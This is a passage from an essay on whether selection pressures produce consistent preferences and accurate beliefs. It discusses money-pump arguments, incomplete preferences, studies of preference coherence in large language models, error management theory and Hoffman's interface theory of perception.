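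Yudkowsky developed the argument on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* turns Omohundro's circular journey into three taxi rides around San Francisco Bay at $50 each, and adds a less obvious example based on the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-ten chance of getting to play. If $u$ is the utility of each prize and winning nothing counts as zero, the first choice requires $u(1) > 0.9\,u(5)$ and the second requires $0.1\,u(1) < 0.09\,u(5)$, which is the opposite.

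Now suppose a switch decides which of the two long-shot gambles such a person will get, and it is set to the $1 million. She pays a cent to switch to the $5 million. Someone then rolls a die to decide whether she gets to play. If she does, she faces the original choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another cent to switch back. If she had left the switch alone, she would have been one or two cents richer in every case. Decision theorists call a strategy like hers dominated, because another strategy does better whatever happens.

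Yudkowsky argued that any strong and general process of improvement should remove behaviour like this, even if nothing in the process identifies it as irrational. Programmers don't want their system to waste money on taxis, a learning system gets less reward when it wastes money, and an agent may notice the waste itself. He concluded that humans won't be able to predict specific inconsistencies in a highly optimised agent, because any that are easy enough for us to foresee will also be easy for the agent to fix. This is compatible with his earlier claim that no argument convinces every possible mind, since consistent agents can still disagree.

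This conclusion is weaker than the claim that advanced agents will *be* consistent, and Yudkowsky listed several ways it could still fail. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent. For example, a mathematician may give a theorem a lower probability than she gives the conjunction of that theorem and a lemma that shows her how to prove it, although a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts. Some inconsistencies might do no harm, in which case nothing would remove them. People might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from changing itself.

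### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Omohundro claimed that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent that obeys certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't cover agents that break them. Showing that those agents can be exploited requires a separate argument for each axiom. Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

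Suppose a collector owns a painting. She would rather have it with the frame intact than damaged, but she has no preference between the painting, in either condition, and a set of old letters. Her lack of preference can't be indifference, since if the letters were exactly as good as the intact painting, they would be better than the damaged one. No single scale of value describes her preferences, because it would have to give the letters the same score as both the intact painting and the damaged one, whose scores differ.

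She seems easy to exploit. A dealer offers her the letters in exchange for the intact painting, and she may accept because she has no preference between them. He then offers her the damaged painting for the letters, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with a worse painting than the one she had. Thornley's rule prevents this kind of loss by forbidding her to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the intact painting, she refuses the damaged one and keeps the letters. She never has to act against a preference to follow the rule, because she has none between the letters and the damaged painting.

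A philosopher who had written a book on money pumps replied that the collector has no reason to follow the rule, because when the dealer makes his second offer, the intact painting is gone and the damaged one is no worse than anything she can still get. In the philosopher's view, a rational choice depends only on the options that remain, and an agent who wants to avoid being exploited could just as well fill in her missing preferences. Thornley answered that he was asking what advanced artificial agents will do, not what they have reason to do. That answer is good enough for the argument from selection, because if the collector keeps her wealth, selection cannot remove her, whether or not she has reason to follow the rule.

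Another critic found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a capable and useful system without it. One candidate is a market, or a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. It has no overall preference between two outcomes that benefit different members, yet a series of changes that every member accepts cannot leave them all worse off. The critic agreed that the market was a good example, but expected trade to bring it closer over time to ranking all outcomes on a single scale. Others thought that gaps in an agent's preferences might be an advantage, because comparing every pair of options takes a lot of effort and an agent that fills the gaps carelessly may end up with cyclic preferences.

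Thornley's rule limits the agent's losses even in the original money pump. When she pays to exchange C for B, she turns down C. If she then refuses everything she likes less than C, she won't accept A, and the trader gets 1 unit from her instead of 3 per round. But she prefers A to the B she is holding, so unlike the collector, she has to act against a preference to save her money. Cyclic preferences are therefore much less of a handicap for an agent who takes into account what she has turned down than for one who simply acts on her preferences.

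### Groups and middlemen

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that exploitation is much of a threat. He pointed out in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001) that every argument of this kind applies to groups as well as to individuals. Suppose Ann has an apple that is worth 1 to her and 3 to Ben. A middleman buys it from Ann for 1.5 and sells it to Ben for 2.5. Seen from outside, the pair has sold an apple and bought it back at a higher price, like the victim of a money pump. Yet Ann and Ben are each better off by 0.5. Towns compete to attract businesses that will "exploit" them in this way, and economists usually welcome such trade. Such trade also makes the group behave more like a single rational agent, since a middleman can no longer profit once the members have made all the trades they want.

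The comparison is weaker than it looks for cyclic preferences. The apple ends up with someone who values it more, whereas the woman who trades C for B, B for A and A for C ends up with what she started with and less money. The comparison works better for beliefs. Suppose Ann gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and Ben gives her 30%. A bookmaker can sell Ann a ticket that pays 1 if the candidate wins, and Ben a ticket that pays 1 if she loses, for 0.65 each. He collects 1.3 and pays out 1, so Ann and Ben together are certain to lose 0.3, even though each expected to gain 0.05.

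Bookmakers can exploit a group whose members disagree about an election, yet such groups have survived for as long as there have been elections. Hanson thought individuals might be similar, because keeping the parts of one mind in agreement also takes effort. He suggested that we care so much about personal consistency because it impresses others as a sign of mental ability. If he is right, inconsistent people may have lost potential mates rather than money, and selection would favour *looking* consistent on the topics that people talk about.

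### From exploitable to eliminated

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asked why an inconsistent agent should want to reform. The trader's victim has lost money, but she considered each exchange an improvement. Why should she judge the result by the lost money and not by the improvements? Grace also pointed out that one inconsistency leads to others. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, is by implication indifferent between $1 and $2, and by further exchanges between almost any two amounts. Someone with such preferences could justify becoming either more or less consistent.

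This is a serious problem for Omohundro's argument about self-improving AI, which requires the AI to want to remove its inconsistencies. Arbital avoids the problem by assuming that the agent consistently prefers more money, or something money can buy, even though its preferences about where to be are inconsistent. The argument from selection doesn't need this assumption, because an agent that loses its wealth has less influence on the market whether or not it cares about the loss.

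But selection can remove inconsistent agents only if someone or something inflicts the losses. Few natural environments contain a trader who offers an animal three swaps in the right order, so animals that break the axioms can survive. An agent can also lose by travelling in circles, without any trader, but only if its environment allows such journeys and it never tires of them. In laboratory experiments, the experimenters inflict the losses themselves by trading against inconsistent people.

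The trader must also keep making the offers, and the victim must keep accepting them. A person who has paid three times to get back to where she began will probably notice. If she then changes her preferences or stops dealing with that trader, she loses only those 3 units. The population may become more consistent through this kind of learning, without anyone being eliminated.

The loss from exploitation can also be too small for selection to act quickly. Suppose someone with 50,000 units meets an exploiter once a year and loses 3 units. Her wealth grows 0.006 percentage points a year more slowly than a consistent rival's. By the earlier arithmetic, consistent agents would need about 150,000 years to go from 1% of all wealth to 99%. Staying consistent can also be costly, since 100 options contain 161,700 sets of three to check for cycles. If checking costs more than 3 units a year, the consistent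 agents fall behind.

These conditions are more likely to hold for some agents than for others. A firm that quotes prices on a public exchange faces skilled opponents all day, so inconsistent prices may lose it a lot of money. A computer program that accepts trades from strangers and keeps no memory of each conversation may be even more exposed, because an opponent can question it thousands of times without the program detecting the pattern.

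### Are trained models becoming more consistent?

We can test Yudkowsky's prediction on large language models, since training improves them without directly targeting consistency. The results depend a great deal on how researchers ask the questions.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, met the stricter requirement that the model follow the ranking at least nine times in ten on every pair.

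A model choosing at random between seven principles would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries, so a rate of sixty percent shows that the models' choices had some structure. But that structure was fragile. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues took each choice from the first word of the answer, with the models' reasoning modes off, so the models might do better if they could reason first.

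Averaging over all the sets made four of the five models look perfectly transitive, with nearly the same ranking, even though for three of the four the average ranking matched none of the individual ones. This matters for the best-known evidence that models choose consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three states. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

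Combining the two orders hides inconsistency that an exploiter could use, since he decides which option to mention first. Even a cycle rate of 1% wouldn't protect a model from someone who can question it freely. He would find a cycle after trying about 100 random sets of three outcomes, and 500 outcomes form more than 20 million such sets.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose, rather than only state a preference. When the tasks were 900 pairs of questions to answer, mostly from Quora, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding six models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second changed this to −0.60. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues preferred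 the results with all the models included because a bias towards one position is itself incoherent, and for the question of exploitation they are right. But much of the improvement may come from better models losing that bias, with little change in how they weigh the options.

The remaining cycles do not look like random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four subjects, from city populations to jokes. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, Chawla and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that a model followed one ranking with independent errors, even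 when they kept the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures fitted only 13 of their 60 sets, but they tested mixtures of strict rankings, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for errors within each ranking.

If a model contains several rankings, it resembles Hanson's groups, which are inconsistent even though every member is consistent. The number of rankings also varied, with no simple relation to the subject. Gemma 4 31B behaved as though it had one ranking for the dilemmas and about three for jokes.

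Language models' probability estimates have a similar weakness. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had more complex logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make it ten times worse.

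*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures something different from the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported, although it looks like the most direct challenge to that trend. The researchers gave models the same problems at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. They called the share due to variance "error-incoherence". This share rose the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models had a lower share on easy questions and, in a trend the researchers described as noisy, a higher share on the hardest.

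Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as variance itself falls. If the error drops from 40 points (30 of bias and 10 of variance) to 10 points (4 and 6), the share rises from 25% to 60%, but the model's behaviour hasn't become more erratic overall. Giving varying answers to a science question is also different from having cyclic preferences. So models can make fewer preference cycles while variance accounts for more of their error. The work of Hägele and colleagues is stronger evidence against Omohundro's picture of a machine that steadily pursues one goal over a long series of actions than against the claim that its stated preferences become more orderly.

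Even coherent preferences may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for good work on realistic tasks. They concluded that coherent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings.

The tests support a modest version of Yudkowsky's prediction. More capable models' preferences form fewer cycles on simple choices, but people can still easily predict some of their inconsistencies, such as a dependence on the order of the options. The improvement is also poor evidence for the exploitation argument, because nothing in these studies suggests that models became more consistent by losing money to traders. Training on better data or for better answers in general could have had the same effect.

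### Who selects AI systems

Companies decide which models to keep, copy and sell, and customers decide which to use. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals. They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection and so will evolve towards selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these conditions, but cattle breeding meets them too, and it produces docile animals. The traits that spread depend on what the people doing the selecting want. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow features from a rival's, which blurs the lines of descent that natural selection depends on.

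A company will fix an AI assistant that wastes its customers' money on circular taxi rides, because the customers will complain, but it has no such motive to remove a cycle in the assistant's opinions about jokes. It may even want some inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal that a model serving many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, which would make its preferences harder to describe with a single ranking. But buyers who want reliable accounts or legal advice may select for consistency far more strongly than any money pump would.

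Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision. Such systems would have to pay for their own computing power, and one that lost resources through bad trades would make fewer copies of itself. Exploitation could then select against inconsistency, as Omohundro expected, at least where other systems had found the weakness.

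## Models of selection on beliefs

An animal takes risks every day by acting on its beliefs, whereas a money pump works only if someone offers the trades. If selection favors true beliefs anywhere, it should favor true beliefs about food and danger. Garcia's rat experiments suggested that selection can preserve a rule that is usually wrong, and a simple model shows when it will. We specify how much each kind of mistake reduces fitness, let the types that lose less fitness multiply faster, and see which type takes over.

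### When one mistake costs more than the other

An animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away costs it 1 unit of fitness in lost time and energy, and a bite that it could have avoided costs 100. If the chance of a snake is $p$, staying costs $100p$ on average, while fleeing costs 1 whatever is in the grass. The animal should therefore flee whenever

$$100p > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.01.$$

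At this threshold, 99 flights in 100 are from nothing.

Suppose snakes cause 2 in every 100 rustles and no animal can tell which ones. Over 100 rustles, a type that always flees does the wrong thing 98 times and loses 100 units. A type that never flees does the wrong thing only twice but loses 200 units, so selection removes it even though it is right 98% of the time.

The size of the effect depends on how unequal the costs are. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, modelled choices of this kind. If $c$ is the loss from fleeing needlessly and $d$ is the loss from failing to flee when there is a snake, the threshold is

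$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

(In the example $d$ is 99, because the animal would have lost 1 by fleeing anyway.) With equal losses, the threshold for fleeing is 50%. If $d$ is twice $c$, the threshold falls to 33%, and if it is ten times $c$, to 9%. Raising $d$ from fifty to a hundred times $c$ lowers the threshold by only one percentage point. This fits Efferson and colleagues' finding that behaviour changes most when the losses go from equal to slightly unequal.

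The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke detector principle. People put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn the toast, because an alarm that stayed silent during a fire would be far worse. Nesse used the principle to explain why fever, vomiting and anxiety so often occur when they do no good. In 2006 the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle applied the same reasoning to human judgement, under the name of error management. According to this theory, selection favours making the less harmful kind of mistake, even if that means making more mistakes overall. One of their examples was that people hear an approaching sound as closer than it is.

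### Cautious action without false belief

An animal that flees from a rustle need not believe anything false. It can correctly put the chance of a snake at 1% and still run, because a bite would be much worse than running for nothing. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised this problem for error management in 2010, and James Marshall and colleagues drew a similar distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief in 2013.

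So the unequal harm done by different mistakes explains cautious behaviour, but not false belief. McKay and Efferson thought that error management added something new about belief only if creatures are limited in their ability to form accurate probabilities. A limit on how they use probabilities would have a similar effect. Suppose an animal acts on whichever possibility it finds more likely, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be. With accurate beliefs, it stands still until the chance of a snake passes 50%. If it would do better to flee whenever the chance is above 1%, it has to treat odds of 1 to 99 as even odds, which means inflating them 99 times. Selection could favour this false belief because it makes up for a crude way of deciding.

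The same inflation harms an animal that already weighs its possible losses. The animal would flee when the true odds were 1 to 9,801, about one chance in 10,000, and lose 1 unit to avoid an average loss of 0.01.

The false belief also affects the animal's other decisions. Suppose the animal also eats snakes, and that eating one provides 3 units of energy while searching the grass uses 1. Searching is worthwhile when the chance of a snake is above one in three. An animal that believes the chance is 50% when it is really 1% will search, and will get back an average of 0.03 units for each unit it uses. With an accurate estimate, the animal can make both decisions well by fleeing above one probability and hunting above another.

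A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalled the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that survives more often because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The bias helps only if it is limited to predators, because an animal that also underestimated distances when leaping over ditches would land in them. The philosopher Christopher Stephens examined such better-safe-than-sorry cases in 2001 and concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, but not all.

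It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether a belief is false. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes a task in which people say which of two equally common stimuli they saw, earning 2 for a correct "A" and 4 for a correct "B". When unsure, they should lean towards B. Someone who wrongly thinks that A is twice as common will not lean either way, because she expects the same reward from both answers ($\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4$), so her choices look balanced despite her false belief. An experimenter could detect the false belief by making the two rewards equal, since the person would then lean towards A.

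A mind with a built-in bias may still learn the truth. In the model of Efferson and colleagues, people update their beliefs on what they perceive, but a bias they don't know about makes them perceive signs of a snake too often. Suppose there is no snake, and a woman thinks her glimpses are right 60% of the time. Without the bias, 40% of her glimpses would seem to show a snake, and her belief in it would fall on average. If the bias raises that share to 60% or more, her belief rises on average wherever it started. But suppose she thinks her glimpses are right 90% of the time, and the bias raises her false sightings from 10% to 20%. Her belief then rises on average only while it is below 12.5% and falls if it is higher, so she never quite rules out the snake but doesn't become convinced of it either.

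Efferson and colleagues concluded that a bias has to be strong to send beliefs in the wrong direction. In an experiment, they also tried to activate a supposed bias towards seeing other minds behind events, but detected no effect on people's choices. The bias may be weak, or their cue may have failed to activate it.

False beliefs can also spread because they affect how agents interact, as overconfidence may in contests. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models agents that choose the best action given their beliefs about the payoffs, and those beliefs evolve. In the less competitive environments, the agents evolved false beliefs that made them cooperate more than accurate beliefs would have. An agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better than them in the short term.

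### Misbeliefs that help in themselves

In their 2009 paper, McKay and Dennett mainly looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured as such. To qualify, a misbelief had to have been regularly useful in the evolutionary past, not just by luck. It could not be a cautious policy that an observer had mistaken for a belief, which excludes the fleeing animal. The belief itself also had to help, and not be a by-product of a system that was useful for other reasons. Of the candidates they examined, they accepted only positive illusions, which are people's flattering beliefs about themselves.

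Positive illusions are a better example of beneficial false belief than the imaginary snake because their benefit may not depend on any choice. If a sick man's unjustified optimism helps him recover by making him less anxious, an accurate belief combined with better decisions would not have had the same effect. But if the optimism helps only by making him take his medicine, he could have taken it while knowing that his chances were poor. A correlation between optimism and health cannot show which of these is happening, or even that optimism improves health, since healthy people have more reason to be optimistic.

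### The price of accuracy

So far the animals have had their estimates for nothing. Suppose instead that an animal can find out for certain what is in the grass, by stopping to look at a cost of $k$. Without looking, it makes the cheaper choice and loses 1 or $100p$, whichever is smaller. If it looks, it flees only from real snakes, so it loses $p$ on average, plus the cost of looking. Looking pays when

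$$k < \min(1,\, 100p) - p.$$

The right-hand side is greatest at the threshold of 1%, where looking is worth 0.99 units. If only one rustle in 10,000 is a snake, looking is worth about 0.01 units, and an animal that never checks will outbreed one that loses even 0.02 units by checking. If half of all rustles are snakes, looking is worth 0.5 units. Selection for accuracy is strongest where the best choice is in doubt, and it can be very weak for beliefs that would rarely change what the animal does.

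The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith studied when responding to a cue is better than doing the same thing every time, and found that it depends on how reliable the cue is and what is at stake. Suppose snakes cause 2% of rustles and a cue is right 65% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. An animal that always flees loses 1 unit per rustle on average, while one that follows the cue loses 1.06 because the cue misses too many snakes.

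The animal in that example would do better to ignore the cue, and if it can, having the cue does it no harm as long as perceiving it uses no resources. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, checked this in a small model world with four equally likely states and three yes-or-no tasks. They compared all 135 cases where one way of perceiving that world made every distinction another made, and more. The finer perception allowed a better score in 90 cases and an equal one in 45.

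A less informed agent can do better than a more informed one if information reduces payoff. In the study's four-state world, an agent that cannot tell any of the states apart is right half the time. One that can tell a single state from the other three has about 0.81 bits of information and can be right three quarters of the time. If each bit reduces payoff by more than 0.25/0.81 ≈ 0.31 units, the ignorant agent does better. The study is an unreviewed preprint that uses invented values for this reduction and does not model reproduction, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not show how it works out for real animals.

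Animals might also become more accurate as they evolve more efficient ways of processing information. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) predicts a limit to this. If an environment becomes more complex faster than perception becomes more efficient, organisms should stop improving at the border between coarse and fine perception.

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko used similar reasoning to explain superstition in 2009. In their model, an animal can treat one event as a sign of another at a cost $c$, and it gains $b$ if the two really are connected. Selection favours responding when

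$$pb > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a real connection. This is the snake rule again, and the needless responses are the apparent superstitions. Foster and Kokko expected mistakes to be most common when the real connection is weak to moderate. If it is strong, the response is usually right, and if it is very weak, the response does not pay at all.

They also found that an animal can respond to events that *never* cause anything, provided it cannot assign separate probabilities to events that differ. Suppose that 40% of rustles come from grass, where the chance of a snake is 5%, and 60% come from trees, where there are no snakes. An animal that cannot tell these sounds apart faces an overall chance of 2%, so it should flee from all of them. To an observer, its fear of rustling trees looks absurd. Learning to tell the two sounds apart would save it 0.6 units per rustle, so the fear should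 disappear if learning takes less than that. As with the snake, the model explains the behaviour but does not show what the animal believes.

### Beliefs that cost the believer almost nothing

Some human beliefs have large consequences, but hardly any of those consequences fall on the believer. A voter may mistakenly support a trade policy that would cost her $5,000 a year. If her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, her mistake costs her an expected $0.0005 for each year the policy lasts. If the belief makes her feel good or pleases her friends, she gains by keeping it.

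The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. On his account, people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the harm they would suffer if it were wrong, and they hold fewer false beliefs when that harm is greater. *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, a LessWrong post that applies the idea to people's beliefs in general, quotes his example of soldiers who believe that death in a holy war brings great rewards. The belief is harmless at home, but when a battle turns against them it could get them killed, so they abandon it and run away. Once they are safe, they believe it again.

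The post adds that people in rich countries owe much of their comfort to science, but enjoy that comfort whether or not they reason scientifically. Accurate belief about large questions is then a public good, but the friendship and self-respect that come from a convenient belief go to the person who holds it. Selection among individuals would not remove convenient beliefs, and might spread them. A country full of mistaken voters may do worse than its neighbours, but its voters share the loss equally, whatever each of them believes.

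One commenter thought the theory implied that people in desperate circumstances should be the most rational, but believed the opposite. This objection isn't decisive, since poor people may also have had less schooling. A more serious problem is that Caplan's soldiers must notice when their belief becomes dangerous. A man who refuses a treatment because he wrongly thinks it is poison suffers the full consequences, perhaps death, and may never suspect that his belief caused them. The theory applies best when the believer still has, at some level, a fair idea of the danger, and in that case he is not entirely wrong about the world.

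### "Fitness beats truth"

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further, arguing that selection favours perceptions that are false about nearly everything. In his interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop. A blue square icon lets us open or delete a file, but it doesn't mean that the file is blue or square. He suggests that even space and time may be part of the display.

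*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water of medium saltiness. Suppose the frog sees every pool as either red or green, and there are 11 levels of salt, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. These payoffs come from the paper's simulations. A "veridical" frog, whose colours follow the order of the salt levels, might see levels 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green. An "interface" frog sees the good levels, 4 to 8, as green and the rest as red. With these payoffs, if each frog chooses between two random pools, the interface frog gets an average payoff of 13.9 and the veridical frog 10.7, compared with 10.2 for choosing blindly.

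*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) compares competing perceptual strategies under replicator dynamics, the standard model in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Hoffman's group also used genetic algorithms, programs that begin with random ways of perceiving, let agents choose resources, and copy the successful agents with occasional mutations. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark) reports that strategies tuned to fitness can drive accurate perception to extinction in these games.

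One objection is that the veridical frog is badly designed. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* says that in one of the games, the accurate organism's two middle categories straddled the best level of the resource, so it could not see the differences that mattered most. The frog above has the same flaw, and it earns 12.0 if we move its boundary to between levels 3 and 4. Hoffman and his co-authors replied in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that they had tested every possible definition of accurate perception and that none could compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness.

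They are right about this frog, though the reason is less alarming than their conclusion. A frog with 11 colours, one for each level, can always pick the better pool and earns 14.9. But a frog with six colours, one for each different payoff, also earns 14.9. Accurate perception loses only if colours are scarce or each one reduces the frog's payoff, because it uses some colours to mark differences that don't matter for laying eggs.

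### What the theorem compares

In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues turned the simulations into a theorem, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. It compares two strategies for choosing between options on the basis of what an animal senses. As *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes them, the "truth" strategy takes each sensation $x$, finds the single most probable state of the world $w$, and treats it as certain. It then picks the option whose supposed state has the highest payoff. The "fitness" strategy weights the payoff $f(w)$ of every possible state by its probability,

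$$F(x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, f(w),$$

and picks the option with the highest $F$.

Suppose an animal can take either of two paths. On one lies something long and thin, which is a stick with probability 90% and a snake with probability 10%. The other is full of brambles, and the animal will certainly lose 1 unit by taking it. An animal using the truth strategy concludes that the thing is a stick, takes that path, and loses 10 units on average. An animal using the fitness strategy takes the path with the brambles, because it always picks the option with the highest average payoff. The fitness strategy can therefore never do worse on average than another strategy with the same sensations.

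Like the crude animal, the truth strategy acts on whatever it finds most likely, and it loses because it discards uncertainty. An animal that believed an object was 90% likely to be a stick and 10% likely to be a snake would have a more accurate belief than one that was sure it was a stick. If it also weighed how bad each mistake would be, it would choose exactly as the fitness strategy does. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that selection eliminates accurate belief.

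Hoffman could answer that the winning animal doesn't have to represent any probabilities, because evolution might connect each sensation directly to an act that has worked well. That is possible, but it leaves open how evolution finds the right connections, and *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the theorem gives no guidance on this. The paper also calls the basic result circular, since the result is only that evolution favours whatever improves fitness.

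Another argument from Hoffman's group concerns whether selection makes perception preserve order and structure. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) proves that a payoff function picked at random almost never does so when there are many states. For example, if 11 levels of a resource have 11 different payoffs in random order, the payoffs rise or fall steadily in only 2 of 39,916,800 arrangements. But payoffs in nature are not random in this way. Slightly saltier water is usually slightly better or slightly worse for the eggs, and the frog's payoffs rise and fall only once.

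### One perception, many goals

The result depends on the assumption that perception serves a single purpose. Berke and colleagues gave the frog a second need, to eat fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Suppose the payoff for feeding falls steadily from 20 at the lowest salt level to 0 at the highest. The pools that the interface frog sees as green and those it sees as red then both have an average feeding payoff of 10, so seeing the colors doesn't help it find food. The original veridical frog, with its boundary between levels 6 and 7, earns 13.0 from feeding. If the frogs feed and lay equally often, their totals are nearly the same, 23.9 for the interface frog and 23.7 for the veridical one. If they feed twice as often as they lay, the veridical frog does much better.

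Berke and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Each simulation had 1,000 agents, which saw each of 11 resource levels as one of two colours and made 100 choices per generation. The agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with a small chance of mutation, for 1,500 generations. An agent always knew which task it faced, but it could not change how it saw the resources. With one task, the most common strategy at the end was veridical in 8% of 1,000 simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

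In these simulations, "veridical" means only that the colours follow the real order of the levels. Most of the winners split the 11 levels into a low half and a high half, which is accurate but crude. The number of tasks needed is also large, although it depends on the researchers' choice to draw the payoffs for each task independently. They list 17 uses for a tree branch, from firewood to a mast, but nobody has counted how many independent tasks a frog has.

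If perception tracked the average payoff over all tasks, as Hoffman might propose, it would mislead both a hungry frog, which needs fresh water, and a frog ready to lay, which needs medium water. He could also suppose that the display changes with the goal, so that the frog sees one false world when hungry and another when laying. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Psychologists once reported that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for why they were wearing the pack. How far goals can change perception is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues state explicitly that their argument depends on the answer.

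Other replies to Hoffman appeal to different demands on perception. The vision scientist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015 that an animal has to keep its internal state within limits. If it perceives only that its salt level is bad, it doesn't know whether to drink or to eat salt. The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's argument works only for creatures that respond to a single cue. Suppose a berry is safe if it is red in summer or green in winter, and poisonous otherwise. If the seasons are equally long, red and green berries are equally good on average, so a colour sense tuned to payoff alone would not distinguish them. But a creature that learns the season in some other way needs to see the real colour, because it can identify safe berries only from colour and season together.

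Movement also favors accurate perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that visual perception requires accurate internal models and that fitness in this domain depends on truth. According to *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024), an animal's fitness depends on states of the world that obey the laws of geometry and physics, so the models in its brain cannot depart far from those laws. A bat that chases a moth from a new angle each night uses the same sense of space every time, so its situation resembles Berke's 2,000 tasks.

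When Hoffman and Singh considered creatures with many goals in 2012, they saw no principled reason why these should perceive more accurately, but left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint from March 2026, offers a proof that they do if perception stays fixed across tasks. He measures how much it matters to tell two states $w_1$ and $w_2$ apart by the average squared difference in their payoffs over all the creature's tasks:

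$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\bigr].$$

Whenever perception merges two states, this quantity adds to the creature's average error. For laying eggs, salt levels 3 and 9 both have a payoff of 10, so merging them does no harm. For feeding, their payoffs are 16 and 4. If the tasks are equally common, $\sigma^2$ is (0 + 144)/2 = 72, so merging them does harm overall. Dalla Riva proves that, in his model, selection leads to perception that distinguishes every pair of states whose payoffs differ in at least one task, provided the creature has enough different percepts and mutation can reach such a design. With a single task, the same mathematics gives Hoffman's result.

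When $\sigma^2$ is zero, selection has nothing to act on, and perception can merge the two states without lowering any payoff. Adding tasks can only increase the number of distinctions a creature needs, but the creature still needs only those that affect some payoff. The frog's tasks require it to tell fresh water from salt water, but would never require it to know that salt is made of sodium and chlorine.

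## Models in which selection favours inconsistent choices

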